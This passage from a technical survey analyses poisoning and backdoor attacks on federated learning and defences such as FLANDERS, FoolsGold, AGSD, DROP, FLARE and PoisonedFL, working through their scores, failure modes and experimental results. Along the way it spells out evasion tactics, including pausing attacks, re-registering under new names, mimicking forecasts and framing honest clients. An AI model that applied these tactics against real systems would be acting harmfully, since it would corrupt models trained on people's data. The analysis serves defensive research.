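5. Before the next forecast, it replaces each rejected column with the same client's earlier model or with the global model.

The server has no past updates to forecast from in the first round, so it needs to start with a robust rule such as the trimmed mean.

In the main tests, 100 clients all took part in each of 50 rounds, and the experimenters drew a new set of malicious clients every round. With 20% malicious, FLANDERS found all of them and rejected no honest clients under three of four attacks, on all four image data sets. Under the fourth attack, which searches for the most damaging update that the aggregation rule will accept, only 13% of the clients it rejected on MNIST were malicious, compared with the 20% expected from rejecting clients at random. With 80% malicious,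 it identified every client correctly under all four attacks. The paper's explanation is that, because most clients were malicious, the fourth attack moved their models so far from the honest ones that they were easy to detect.

The effect on MNIST accuracy with plain averaging was large:

| Attack | 20% malicious: no filter | 20% malicious: FLANDERS | 80% malicious: no filter | 80% malicious: FLANDERS |
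|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 18% | 86% | 18% | 75% |
| A Little Is Enough | 12% | 83% | 11% | 84% |
| Optimised against the rule | 63% | 62% | 21% | 84% |
| Min-Max | 34% | 85% | 11% | 82% |

Min-Max makes a malicious update as extreme as possible while keeping it within the spread of the honest ones. These figures are each run's best accuracy, which makes an unstable run look better than it was. The models were also weak. Without any attack, plain averaging reached 86% on MNIST but only 6% on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. When 20% of clients were malicious, Bulyan did about as well without FLANDERS, reaching 81% to 88% on MNIST. FLANDERS is therefore most useful when there are too many malicious clients for a rule that doesn't use past updates.

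The main weakness of FLANDERS is that the tested version depends on the number of malicious clients, although the paper presents the method as not needing it. In the tests, this number was fixed and the server kept exactly as many updates as there were honest clients. If the server keeps 80 of 100 updates and the number of malicious clients rises from 20 to 30 in one round, at least ten malicious updates get through, however good the scores are. The paper suggests instead accepting every client whose score is below a fixed limit, which would adapt to the number of malicious clients, but the reported tests don't use this version.

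### When the server has hardly seen a client

FoolsGold works better than the other methods when histories are short, because its comparison works to some extent with a single update per client. FLDetector needs the client's previous gradient. If the server samples 1% of clients per round, FLDetector's average takes as long to accumulate as a client's momentum does. By the time a client is sampled again, the model has also changed too much for FLDetector's correction, which assumes small steps.

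FLANDERS has its fallback score, and one experiment shows what happens when the server needs it often. Ten clients, two of them malicious, trained on MNIST under the Min-Max attack, and the server sampled some of them at random:

| Clients sampled per round | Chance that a sampled client was in the previous round | Updates kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1 | 75% |
| 5 | 50% | 3 | 83% |
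| 10 | 100% | 8 | 92% |

Missing history is only one possible reason for the decline. The server also learned from fewer clients per round, which would slow training even without an attack. When it sampled five clients, it always discarded two, although only one was malicious on average, so it lost about one honest update per round. When it sampled two, both were malicious about once in 45 rounds, and it had to accept one of them. A run with the same sampling and no attackers would show how much of the 17-point gap comes from detection, but the paper doesn't report one.

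According to the FLANDERS paper, the method is not expected to help much with large populations of phones, because most clients would have no recent history and FLANDERS would then behave much like Krum.

### When attackers pause

An attacker can evade FoolsGold by poisoning less often. Fung and colleagues describe malicious clients that compute how similar the sums of their past updates are to each other, and send a poisoned update only while that similarity is below a set limit. Otherwise they send noise. With two such clients on MNIST, FoolsGold detected the attack when the limit was above 0.27. With a limit of 0.01, FoolsGold did not detect the attack, but the clients poisoned so rarely that the attacker needed at least ten of them for every honest client that held the targeted digit. Under plain averaging, the attacker needs only slightly more malicious clients than honest ones with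 that digit.

Pausing is therefore a disadvantage for the attacker, though it may be a small one where fake accounts are cheap. Fung and colleagues suggest comparing random subsets of past updates so that the attacker can't calculate the server's similarity scores exactly, but they did not test this.

The lifetime sum also gives dormant clients a long head start. Suppose two malicious clients behave honestly for 100 rounds, each sending updates of length 1 in its own constant direction, at right angles to the other's. They then both switch to the same malicious update, also of length 1 and at right angles to both earlier directions. After $k$ attack rounds, the similarity of their sums is

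$$\frac{k^2}{100^2 + k^2}.$$

If some other client resembles no other client, both attackers keep their full weight for 77 attack rounds, and their weight reaches zero only in the 129th. Real honest updates partly cancel over time, so the delay would usually be shorter. A sum over only recent rounds would react faster but contain more noise, which is the same trade-off as in choosing how long momentum's memory should be.

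With FLDetector, a client's honest rounds lower its average suspicion score, as the three-client example shows. FLANDERS evaluates each round separately and readmits a rejected client as soon as its updates match the forecast. This is deliberate, so that clients that alternate between malicious and honest behaviour can contribute in their honest rounds. But it also means that an attacker faces no lasting penalty for being caught and can try again in the next round.

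### When identities change

A client that re-registers under a new name has no recorded history. This matters less for FoolsGold if several new clients attack together, because their updates will resemble each other from the first round. If the server also compares new clients' updates with the stored sums of absent clients' updates, even a single new attacker's updates may resemble those of earlier attackers.

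In the FLANDERS tests, FLDetector did no better than chance at identifying malicious clients. With 20% of clients malicious, 18% to 22% of those it removed were malicious, and with 80% malicious, the figure was 79% or 80%. It failed because it averaged its scores over 20 rounds while the malicious set changed every round, so the averages described clients whose roles had already changed. The FLANDERS paper acknowledges that FLDetector's approach works well when the same clients are malicious throughout. The comparison is good evidence that FLDetector fails when the malicious clients change rapidly, but it doesn't show how FLDetector compares with FLANDERS when they stay the same.

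An attacker who knows the forecasting method can also imitate it. In a test with 20 clients, five of them malicious, the attackers fitted the same forecasting model to their own updates and submitted its predictions. These predictions are poor models, but they match the server's forecasts. When the attackers knew which parameters the server had sampled, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10% with FLANDERS and 25% without it. When they had to guess the parameters, accuracy was 43% with FLANDERS and 45% without it. An operator who uses FLANDERS should therefore sample the parameters at random and keep them secret.

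### When honest data change

The data on a phone change when its owner moves to another country or starts writing in another language. Suppose the steady client in the three-client example begins sending values of about 2 instead of 1. If the server records values as received, the change causes a single error of about 1.1 and raises the ten-round average error only to 0.2. Averaging protects this client for the same reason it protects the client that attacks every fifth round.

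The honest client fares much worse if the server scores single rounds with a limit of 0.5 and replaces suspicious values. The server rejects the client's new value and keeps the old one in the record, so the next honest value looks just as wrong, and the client may be excluded permanently. FLANDERS could also exclude a client whose data have changed permanently, although its forecasts also draw on other clients. The experiments kept each client's data fixed, so they don't show how often this happens. The server could accept a client's new level after several consistent rounds, but a patient attacker could exploit that too.

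FoolsGold reacts slowly to changes in clients' data because it sums each client's updates over many rounds, and these changes matter only if they make honest clients more alike. It can also mistake honest clients for colluders when the data hasn't changed. In one test on network-intrusion records with a single attacker, it penalised an honest client for supposedly colluding with the attacker.

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detectors still often classify honest clients as malicious, especially when some attackers aim to lower overall accuracy and others target particular inputs. Its method, SafeFL, generates synthetic test data from the sequence of global models and classifies clients by how their models behave on those data, so it doesn't rely on a client's updates being consistent.

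### Tracing attackers after the attack

An attacker who alternates between honest and malicious rounds may get a backdoor past every check during training. Once someone finds an input that triggers the backdoor, the server can look for the rounds in which the model learned to misclassify that input.

In 2022, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, in *Never Too Late*, tested this idea on an attack of their own. The server drew 10 of 100 clients per round on MNIST. Three malicious clients attacked together in five rounds, with three honest rounds between attacks, and the attack success rate reached about 94%. Neither of the two defences they tried noticed anything unusual. Their tracing method needs one captured input and a full record of the run:

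1. The server feeds the captured input to the global model of every round and compares the output with that of the final, backdoored model, using three measures of similarity.
2. It looks for sudden jumps in similarity from one round to the next. Three anomaly detectors vote on which jumps are suspicious, and the rounds with a majority count as attack rounds.
3. It counts how often each client took part in those rounds and marks clients that appear more than twice.
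4. It subtracts the marked clients' updates in those rounds from the final model and rescales the result.

The jumps matter more than the similarity itself, because every model after the first successful attack inherits the backdoor.

Step 3 relies on attackers appearing together. If an attacker joins half of the attack rounds and an honest client joins a tenth, the attacker is 25 times as likely to appear in both of two given attack rounds. But honest clients outnumber attackers 97 to 3, so on average 0.97 honest clients and 0.75 malicious ones will appear in both rounds. Two appearances are therefore not enough to identify an attacker.

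Zeng and colleagues summarise their method's accuracy as about 80% for attack rounds and about 50% for attackers. The first figure is the share of flagged rounds that were attack rounds, and the method missed many others. When every attacker used the complete trigger, it found about 60% of the attack rounds with three attackers, but only 35% to 48% with twelve. Once the backdoor is established, further attacks hardly change the output, so the method has no jump in output to detect. Depending on the setting, 46% to 79% of the clients marked as attackers were malicious, and the method found 41% to 83% of the malicious clients.

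The repair worked better than these figures might suggest:

| Data set and attack | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, complete trigger | 97.6% | 5.6% | 98.5% | 96.9% |
| MNIST, trigger split among attackers | 98.4% | 18.0% | 98.9% | 95.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, complete trigger | 99.5% | 8.0% | 87.5% | 82.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, trigger split among attackers | 99.8% | 18.9% | 85.3% | 79.9% |

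A likely reason is that the method finds the rounds that changed the model's behaviour most, so the rounds it misses contributed less. Subtraction can't remove all of the poisoning's effects, because honest clients that trained on an already poisoned model passed some of them on in their own updates.

The attacker can defeat step 3 by using each client only once. Five attack rounds with three malicious clients each would then require 15 clients instead of three. Zeng and colleagues found that such an attack plants the backdoor more slowly and that later honest training weakens it more easily.

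#### Measuring each client's influence

Counting appearances isn't the only way to find the culprits. Jia and colleagues' method, FLForensics, estimates how much each client's updates contributed to the mistake. During training the server stores the global model and the clients' updates in some rounds, called check points. Let $x$ be the captured input and $y$ the wrong answer that the model gives. The influence score of client $i$ is

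$$s_i = -\sum_{t} \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t)^{\top} g_{i,t},$$

where the sum covers the check points in which the client took part, $g_{i,t}$ is its update and $\eta_t$ is the server's step size. Each term approximates how much the update lowered the loss for the wrong answer. A high score therefore means that the client pushed the model towards the mistake.

Some honest clients also score high. If the backdoor makes the model classify stop signs as speed limit signs, an honest client with many pictures of speed limit signs also pushes the model towards that label, but for all kinds of inputs. The server therefore computes a second score, $s_i'$, from a random input with the same label $y$. Such a client scores high on both inputs, which distinguishes it from a malicious client that scores high mainly on the captured input.

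The server groups clients with similar pairs of scores and sets aside the groups whose average $s_i$ isn't positive. It then marks the groups whose ratio of $s_i'$ to $s_i$ is no higher than the ratio for all the remaining clients together. For example, suppose a malicious client has $s_i = 6$ and $s_i' = 1$, and an honest one has $s_i = 5$ and $s_i' = 8$. The overall ratio is $9/11 \approx 0.82$. The malicious client's ratio is 0.17 and the honest client's is 1.6, so the server marks only the malicious one.

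Jia and colleagues report accurate tracing on five data sets, including against attackers who adapted to the method. Influence scores suit irregular attackers because a client's honest rounds do little to lower its score, and a client that took part only once can still have a high one. The scores also work for data poisoning, which FLDetector misses. But the server can only score the rounds it stored. If it stores one round in ten and the attacker poisons five rounds chosen at random, there is a 59% chance that it stored none of the five.

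Storing every client update is feasible for a moderate run. With 10 million parameters at four bytes each, ten clients per round and 500 rounds, the updates take up 200 GB. The operator also has to justify keeping them, since individual updates can reveal information about a client's data.

Once the server has a list of suspects, it can subtract their updates, as Zeng and colleagues did, or return to a model stored before the first attack round and retrain without them. Jia and colleagues also mention FedRecover, which recovers a clean model without retraining from scratch. Retraining without an innocent client loses only that client's data, so a list that is half wrong may be good enough for repairing the model, but it isn't good enough for banning clients.

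## Keeping reputation scores when attackers pause

A reputation score is a compromise between removing a suspicious client permanently and judging it anew each round. The server keeps a score for each client, raising it when the client's update looks good and lowering it when the update looks bad. How much an attacker gains by pausing depends on how fast the score rises and falls.

A server can use the score to weight, exclude or select clients. With weighting, a score of 0.5 halves a client's influence, but a model poisoner can cancel this by doubling its update unless the server also clips updates. With exclusion, the server ignores clients whose score is below a cut-off. With selection, it samples clients with high scores more often. This keeps suspected clients out of more rounds, but it also gives the server fewer of their updates to use in correcting a mistaken score.

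### Two update rules worked through

The following examples are idealised calculations, not measurements. Each client starts with a score of 1. The server excludes clients that score below 0.3 but keeps judging their updates. Let $x_t$ be 1 if the server judges the client's update good and 0 if bad.

A moving average that keeps 90% of the old score follows

$$s_t = 0.9\,s_{t-1} + 0.1\,x_t.$$

If a client alternates between good and bad rounds, its score settles between 0.47 and 0.53 and never falls below the cut-off. If it spread its attacks evenly, it could attack in three out of five rounds and keep its score above 0.35. A client with a perfect record could attack 11 times in a row before the server excluded it.

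The other rule multiplies the score by 0.5 after a bad round and by 1.1 after a good one, with a maximum of 1. Since $1.1^8 \approx 2.14$, eight good rounds undo one bad one. The score holds steady when the share of bad rounds is

$$\frac{\ln 1.1}{\ln 1.1 + \ln 2} \approx 12\%.$$

Above that share it drifts towards zero, whoever the client is:

| Client | Moving average | Penalty and recovery factors |
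|---|---|---|
| Honest, wrongly judged bad in 5% of rounds | about 0.95 | usually near 1 |
| Honest with rare data, wrongly judged bad in 15% of rounds | about 0.85 | halves about every 30 rounds |
| Attacks every ninth round | about 0.89 | back at 1 before each attack |
| Attacks every second round | about 0.5 | below 0.3 after the second attack |

The multiplicative rule stops the frequent attacker, but it also excludes the honest client with rare data. Raising the recovery factor to 1.2 would keep that client in, because the limit on bad rounds would rise to 21%. But four good rounds would then undo a bad one, so an attacker could strike every fifth round. Changing the factors can't separate an honest client from an attacker if the server judges their updates bad equally often.

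If the server recognises an update as malicious, it can discard it immediately, whatever the client's reputation score. The score is most useful when the server misjudges the updates in a single round, for instance because malicious clients outnumber honest ones in that round's sample.

### AGSD and rounds with a malicious majority

Several defences sort updates into groups and trust the largest group. In *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning*, Ali, Nepal and colleagues (2024) tested this approach with 45% of clients malicious and clients sampled at random each round. Backdoor success rose gradually over the run and jumped in rounds where malicious clients outnumbered honest ones. With 100 clients and ten sampled per round, that happens in about a quarter of rounds.

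The jumps are consistent with the server having trusted the wrong group, but they don't prove it. A round with a malicious majority also contains more malicious updates, which would do more harm under many rules. A cleaner test would use ten clients and compare an increase from two malicious clients to four with an increase from four to six. If the majority is what matters, the second increase should do much more damage.

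Ali and colleagues' own defence, AGSD, doesn't use the size of a group to decide which one is honest. It relies on two observations about backdoored image classifiers. When someone alters an image slightly to confuse the model, a backdoored classifier tends to give the attacker's chosen class, and it does so with unusually high confidence. Each round has four stages:

1. The server rescales all updates to their median length and averages them into a preliminary model.
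2. It splits the updates into two groups by direction, measured both from the previous model and from the preliminary one.
3. It alters a small set of held-out images so that the preliminary model misclassifies them and tends to give them all the same class. It then runs every client's model on these images and chooses the group with the higher average trust index.
4. It averages the updates from clients that are in the chosen group and also have a positive history.

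#### The trust index

For client $i$, let $\sigma_i$ be the spread of the classes that its model gives to the altered images, and $\eta_i$ its confidence. The server rescales each list of values with the softmax function, which turns them into positive shares $\bar\sigma_i$ and $\bar\eta_i$ that add up to 1. The trust index is

$$\gamma_i = \bar\sigma_i - e^{-W}\,\bar\eta_i, \qquad W = \frac{\max\bar\sigma - \min\bar\sigma}{\operatorname{mean}\bar\sigma - \min\bar\sigma}.$$

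Suppose two honest clients each have a spread share of 0.30 and a confidence share of 0.20, while two malicious clients each have 0.20 and 0.30. Then $W = 2$ and $e^{-W} = 0.135$. The index is 0.27 for the honest clients and 0.16 for the malicious ones, so the server chooses the honest group. It would do the same with six malicious clients and four honest ones, provided the models still differed in this way.

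Contrary to the paper's description, the printed formula doesn't give confidence more weight when the spreads are nearly equal. $W$ doesn't change when all the differences shrink in proportion, and it is never below 1, so the weight on confidence never exceeds 0.37. The paper's algorithm listing omits the minus sign in the exponent, which would make the weight at least 2.7. Anyone implementing AGSD would need to check which version produced the results.

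#### The client history

After each round, the server updates the history $\varphi_i$ of every client that took part:

$$\varphi_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} \varphi_i + \dfrac{\gamma_i}{\max\gamma} & \text{if client } i \text{ is in the chosen group,}\\[2ex] \varphi_i - \left(1 - \dfrac{\gamma_i}{\max\gamma}\right) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the four-client example, each honest client gains 1 point and each malicious one loses 0.42. The rule takes few points from honest clients placed in the wrong group. If every client in a round is honest, their indices are similar, so the rejected ones lose almost nothing.

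The history has no upper limit, so a dormant client can build up credit. If the server draws 10% of clients each round, a client takes part about three times in 30 rounds and can earn up to 3 points. Each rejection subtracts 0.42 points, so a client with 3 points would fall below zero only after eight rejections, which would take about 80 rounds.

Ali and colleagues tested this pattern once, with malicious clients that behaved honestly for 30 rounds and then attacked. The clients' trust index dropped as soon as they began sending backdoored updates, and their history scores started to fall. This is good evidence for the index but little evidence about the history scores, since the index had already exposed the attack and the clients didn't pause again afterwards.

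In another run, malicious updates had a higher average trust index than honest ones for a few rounds around round 80, so the server chose the wrong group. The malicious clients already had negative histories by then, so the server didn't use their updates, but it didn't use the honest ones either. The malicious clients' histories also improved during these rounds, and if the mistakes had continued for longer, the server could have started using their updates again.

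#### Results with 45% malicious clients

In the main tests, the server drew 10 of 100 clients per round, 45 of them malicious, and each malicious client poisoned a quarter of its data. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rates were:

| Defence | Visible trigger | Invisible trigger | Neurotoxin | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 97% | 100% | 73% | 73% |
| Multi-Krum | 29% | 3% | 97% | 6% |
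| FoolsGold | 100% | 98% | 71% | 75% |
| Flame | 89% | 50% | 90% | 42% |
| AGSD | 6% | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| AGSD with unrelated images | 7% | 2% | 4% | 6% |

Flame is a defence that groups updates, clips them and adds noise. IBA is an attack that keeps the backdoored model close to an honest one. AGSD's accuracy on ordinary images was 70% to 71%, compared with 74% for plain averaging without an attack. The success rates of attacks against AGSD were zero on MNIST and at most 8% on GTSRB, the traffic-sign data set.

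The held-out set usually contained 50 labelled images, at most 0.1% of the training data, and ten were enough against the visible trigger. The images don't need to come from the same task, since AGSD also worked when the server used CIFAR-10 pictures to check a traffic-sign model. However, the extra checks made each traffic-sign round take about five times as long.

When 85% of clients were malicious, the visible trigger still succeeded less than 15% of the time. At that share, about 18% of rounds would contain no honest client, so the group AGSD chooses would have to be malicious, and only the clients' histories could keep it out. The malicious clients attacked throughout and had bad records. Nothing would stop clients with clean records that attacked only in such rounds, but when 45% of clients are malicious, only about one in 5,400 rounds of ten clients has no honest client.

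The adaptive attacks in the study changed the content of the updates. Some spread the backdoor over several target classes or partial triggers. Others lowered the model's confidence, trained it to resist altered images, or kept it close to an honestly trained model. The attack with several target classes had the highest success rate against AGSD, at 15%, but it was a weak test because it reached only 28% against plain averaging.

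### DROP and a penalty that attackers can't offset in advance

The method in *DROP* treats the smaller of two groups of updates as suspect and relies on a penalty score to correct the error when malicious clients form the larger group. Every client's penalty $\pi$ starts at zero. Being in the suspect group adds $p$, and any other appearance subtracts $r$, but never takes the penalty below zero:

$$\pi \leftarrow \begin{cases}\pi + p & \text{if the client is in the suspect group,}\\ \max(0,\ \pi - r) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

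Only clients with a penalty of zero contribute to the model, and the server may permanently ban clients whose penalty exceeds a chosen limit. Because the penalty can't go below zero, an attacker can't build up credit by behaving honestly before an attack. If $p = 5$ and $r = 1$, a single detected attack keeps a client out until it has sent five acceptable updates. At 20% participation, that takes about 25 rounds.

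When most of the clients sampled in a round are malicious, the server mistakes the malicious group for the honest one. If it has caught those clients before, their penalties keep them out. But clients with no penalties could stay dormant until such rounds and attack only then. The server would trust them every time, use their updates in the model and penalise the honest clients in the sample instead.

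The paper doesn't test this attacker, and many of its tests can't show how the penalty copes with a malicious majority. For CIFAR-10, the server drew 25 of 50 clients each round. When 20% of the 50 were malicious, those ten clients could never be a majority of the 25 drawn. When 40% were malicious, they would form a majority in about 7% of rounds, or 15 in 200.

Majority rounds also limit how harsh the penalty can be. In that setting, an honest client is wrongly suspected in at least about 6% of its appearances, even if the grouping is otherwise perfect. If $p$ is more than about 16 times $r$, the client's penalty grows faster than good behaviour can reduce it. The paper doesn't report its values of $p$ and $r$.

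The full method also uses knowledge distillation. The server trains a fresh model to imitate the average output of the accepted client models on synthetic images, which removes weak backdoor signals. A lighter version, DROPlet, leaves this out and is therefore the better test of grouping and penalties. In these tests, malicious clients poisoned 2.5% of their data:

| Data set | Malicious clients | Attack success, no defence | DROPlet | Full DROP |
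|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 92% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 99.6% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| CINIC-10, a larger image set | 20% | 99% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| CINIC-10 | 40% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 2.4% |
| EMNIST, handwritten characters | 40% | 100% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

DROPlet succeeded on CIFAR-10 with 40% malicious clients, which suggests that penalties can help against constant attackers, but measuring how much would require a run without the penalties. DROPlet failed on CINIC-10, so penalties aren't enough on every task. Distillation fixed that failure but reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 86% to 71%.

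The adaptive attacks were Neurotoxin and Chameleon. Chameleon fits poisoned images to the features of similar honest ones. Full DROP kept the success of both attacks below 2% when clients held similar data. Chameleon succeeded almost every time against DROPlet on CIFAR-10 at the two lowest poisoning rates, so the penalty was not based on reliable judgements. The set of malicious clients stayed the same in all the tests.

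### Selecting clients by the worse of two records

A long record lets an attacker live off old good behaviour, and a short one lets it recover quickly. Wan, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, keep both. The server counts how many of a client's updates it has judged good and bad over the whole run, and does the same for the last ten times it selected the client. It uses whichever record has the lower share of good updates. If that record contains $B$ good and $M$ bad updates, the server draws the client's selection probability from a Beta distribution:

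$$p_i \sim \text{Beta}(1+B,\ 1+M), \qquad \text{average } \frac{1+B}{2+B+M}.$$

The distribution gives values between 0 and 1 that vary less as the record grows. If a client sends 95 good updates followed by five bad ones, its overall record alone would give an average selection probability of 0.94, but the actual average is 0.5 because five of its last ten updates were bad. A client with 50 bad updates followed by ten good ones has a perfect recent record, but its overall record keeps the average at 0.18.

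A patient attacker can still exploit the rule. After 100 good updates, ten attacks in a row reduce its average probability to 0.08. Ten more good updates clear the attacks from the recent record, and the overall record then gives 0.91. This recovery is slow because the server rarely selects a client with a low probability, but one burst of attacks has almost no lasting effect on a client with a long good record.

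The judgements come from the defence's other parts. One rejects updates that point in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.8), and another removes outliers. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal updates, then corrects small distortions in the rest. An attacker could use the similarity test to frame an honest client. If a malicious client obtains an honest update and sends a copy, the server rejects both updates and records both as bad.

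Wan and colleagues tested their defence against A Little Is Enough, the short reversed updates from *Fall of Empires*, label flipping, sign flipping, and a mixture in which half the attackers used A Little Is Enough and half flipped labels. With 15 of 50 clients malicious, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73% to 74%, close to the 75.5% that plain averaging reached without an attack. Removing the selection rule lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 3.4 points, so most of the protection came from the filters. Wan and colleagues say they use recent behaviour because attackers may build trust before attacking, but they didn't test such attackers.

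### Partial weights in FLARE

*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) tested clients that switch between honest and malicious updates. (*DROP* compares itself with an unrelated 2022 defence also called FLARE.) The 2025 defence combines three scores, which measure whether an update points in the same direction as the client's past updates, how far it lies from the round's average, and how regularly the client takes part and responds.

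The server compares the combined score $R$ with a threshold $\Theta$, whose base value is 0.5. It gives full trust to clients with $R \ge \Theta$, reduces the weight of those between $\Theta/2$ and $\Theta$, and excludes the rest. It also clips updates to the median length, so a client can't make up for a low weight by sending a longer update. Good behaviour adds 0.05 to the score, and suspicious behaviour subtracts 0.15.

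With those steps alone, a client's score stays level if the server judges a quarter of its rounds bad. The tested attackers sent harmful updates in 30% of rounds, so they would lose 0.10 points every ten rounds if the server caught every attack. An attacker active in 20% of rounds would gain 0.10 points under the same condition. The test therefore used an attack rate that favours the defence.

The printed algorithm shortens the memory further, because the server recalculates a client's score from the three components each time the client takes part and overwrites the stored value. The direction score keeps 70% of its old value each time, so it reflects only about the last three appearances. Sitting out a round also adds 0.05 to a client's stored score if the client is above the exclusion limit.

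Attackers could also exploit the threshold, which falls by 0.05 for every 10% of updates that look suspicious, to avoid excluding too many clients during an attack. If four of ten updates look suspicious early in training, the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.3 and the exclusion limit from 0.25 to 0.15. An attacker could send obviously bad updates through some clients to lower the threshold and help others stay in.

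With 20% of 100 clients malicious and ten drawn per round, Younesi and colleagues report 87.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the switching attack. Their detection results are harder to interpret. They use the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged clients that are malicious with the share of malicious clients that the server flags. Under the switching attack, the F1 score was 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.89 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. But they also report 0.96 on MNIST with no attack, when there were no malicious clients to detect. If the score instead measures how well the server identifies honest clients, accepting every client would give 0.89 when 20% are malicious.

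FLARE did much worse against the A Little Is Enough attack, with F1 scores of 0.29 on CIFAR-10 and 0.23 on SVHN. The study also introduced a mimicry attack that mixes an honest update with a plausible synthetic one and adds a small shift in the same direction each round. Against this attack, FLARE's F1 scores were 0.71 on CIFAR-10 and 0.51 on SVHN.

### Newcomers and attackers who return under new names

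A new name helps a caught attacker whenever newcomers start with a better score than the attacker's current one. The four defences differ in how much they offer:

| Defence | Newcomer's starting position | When a new name helps | Pausing attackers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGSD | The paper gives no starting history | When the old history is negative | Honest for 30 rounds, then attacking |
| DROP | Penalty of 0, full trust | After any penalty or ban | None |
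| Four-pronged defence | Average selection probability of 0.5 | When the current average is below 0.5 | None |
| FLARE | Score of 0.5 | When the current score is below 0.5 | Malicious in 30% of updates |

DROP is the most exposed to attackers who re-register, because a new name removes every penalty. In a round with a malicious majority, only the penalty keeps the malicious group out before distillation. AGSD's treatment of new clients depends on the starting value of their histories, which is not stated. The server checks a client's history before updating it, so if histories start at zero, it ignores every client's first update. One acceptable update would then be enough to earn a positive history.

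The four-pronged defence has all clients take part in the first ten rounds so that the server can collect information about each of them. Clients that join later miss this period, and dormant attackers can use it to build a good reputation by behaving honestly. FLARE assumes that clients can't forge identities, so an app that anyone can install needs some check on registration before using it.

An operator can also put newcomers on probation, scoring their first few updates (five, for example) without using them. Hospitals that take part in every round would soon finish probation, but most phones never would. For phones, it may be better to accept newcomers' updates but limit their combined weight in each round, for example to 10%. An attacker who keeps changing names then has to share that 10% with honest newcomers.

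### Honest clients with rare data

If the server keeps misjudging an honest client with rare data, a reputation score turns those mistakes into a lasting penalty. Under DROP, such a client's penalty may never return to zero. Selecting clients by reputation can also increase the share of attackers in the sample. Suppose 20% of clients are dormant attackers with perfect records, and the server has misjudged three of the last ten updates from every honest client. The four-pronged rule then gives attackers an average selection probability of 0.92 and honest clients 0.67, which raises the expected malicious share of the sample from 20% to about 26%.

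On traffic signs, AGSD kept 86% to 89% accuracy when the data were split only slightly unevenly across clients. With a more uneven split, its accuracy fell to 9%. With unrelated images, it fell to 54%, and the backdoor succeeded 45% of the time. Plain averaging still had 91% accuracy with the same split, but the backdoor succeeded almost every time. Attacks on full DROP succeeded 81% to 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 when clients' data differed, although the rate stayed at or below 16.5% on handwritten characters.

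The four-pronged defence did better. On CIFAR-10, with each client holding mostly images of one class and 30% of clients using the A Little Is Enough attack, it reached 53.6% accuracy, compared with 54.4% for plain averaging without an attack. With 50 clients and ten classes, about five clients shared each dominant class, so the result doesn't show what happens to a client whose data resemble nobody else's.

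FLARE's partial weights suit a client with rare data better than a strict cut-off, because the model can still learn something from it. Comparing the client with its own past also helps, since rare data can be consistent over time. However, this comparison also favours an attacker that sends similar malicious updates from the start. The main safeguard against that attacker is then the distance from the round's average, which also penalises clients with rare data.

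An operator can check for this problem by grouping clients by region, language or device type and comparing their scores. If one group scores low, the operator can test the model on trusted examples from that group. Poor accuracy suggests that the server is excluding data the model needs. Letting those clients' scores recover faster, or giving the clients a minimum weight, may then be worthwhile even though it gives attackers more opportunity.

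## Testing a defence against attackers who adapt to it

The attackers in the reputation tests mostly adapted the content of their updates but followed a fixed timetable. A real attacker can study a defence and change both the content and the timing. Researchers have been developing attacks and defences in response to each other since about 2017, and most attacks have succeeded by violating an assumption that the previous defence relied on.

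### Which assumption each attack broke

The table covers the earlier moves, all described in previous sections.

| Attack | Assumption it broke | Reply | Did the reply restore the assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scaled-up update (model replacement, 2018) | A single client has little influence on the average | Clipping | Yes for a single update, but Anticipate gets past clipping over many rounds |
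| Small shifts within the honest spread (A Little Is Enough and *Fall of Empires*, 2019) | Harmful updates lie far from honest ones | Client momentum, which narrows the honest spread | Yes, while the same clients stay malicious |
| Moving the attack between clients (Dorfman and colleagues, 2024) | The malicious set is fixed | DynaBRO, which replaces memory with extra gradients in each round | Yes, for a malicious minority and similar honest data |

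The more recent attacks target detectors that use past updates, and rules such as Krum that select updates by distance.

### PoisonedFL and small errors that add up

Small malicious shifts add up over many rounds only if they keep the same direction. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* found that older attacks lose much of their effect because they reverse direction between rounds. In a test on MNIST with a trimmed mean, one older attack kept its direction for most parameters during roughly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error was high. Later, the attack reversed direction for more than 40% of parameters from one round to the next, and the model recovered.

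In PoisonedFL, the study's own attack, the attacker picks a random direction for every parameter at the start and keeps it for the whole run. The attacker weakens its updates when it infers from recent global models that the server is filtering them out. It sees the global models that the server sends to clients, but not the honest clients' updates, their data or the defence. The malicious clients are fake phones, which the attacker can simulate on a laptop.

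The experiments covered plain averaging and eight defences on five data sets. PoisonedFL raised the error rate in all 45 combinations, by 16 to 91 percentage points, and in 29 of them the final model was close to random guessing or worse.

The PoisonedFL experiments used 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones by default, and the server drew 10% of them in each round. A round of 144 clients then includes 24 malicious ones on average, and usually between 16 and 32. The count varies only by chance and practically never reaches 72, the number needed to make a median fail outright, so PoisonedFL damaged the median without such rounds. According to the study, guarantees didn't help because their assumptions about the data often don't hold, and because a limit on how far the parameters move doesn't guarantee a small change in the error rate.

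FLDetector assumes that malicious clients' updates don't follow from their past ones, so it has difficulty catching an attacker who keeps a constant direction. The study also tried a detector designed to catch PoisonedFL by flagging clients that keep the same direction for too long. The attacker evaded it by reversing a small, random part of the directions in each round. This weakened the attack only slightly, and FLDetector's assumption still didn't hold.

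An operator can still attack the problem at registration, since PoisonedFL depends on getting hundreds of fake clients accepted.

### Clients under one coordinator

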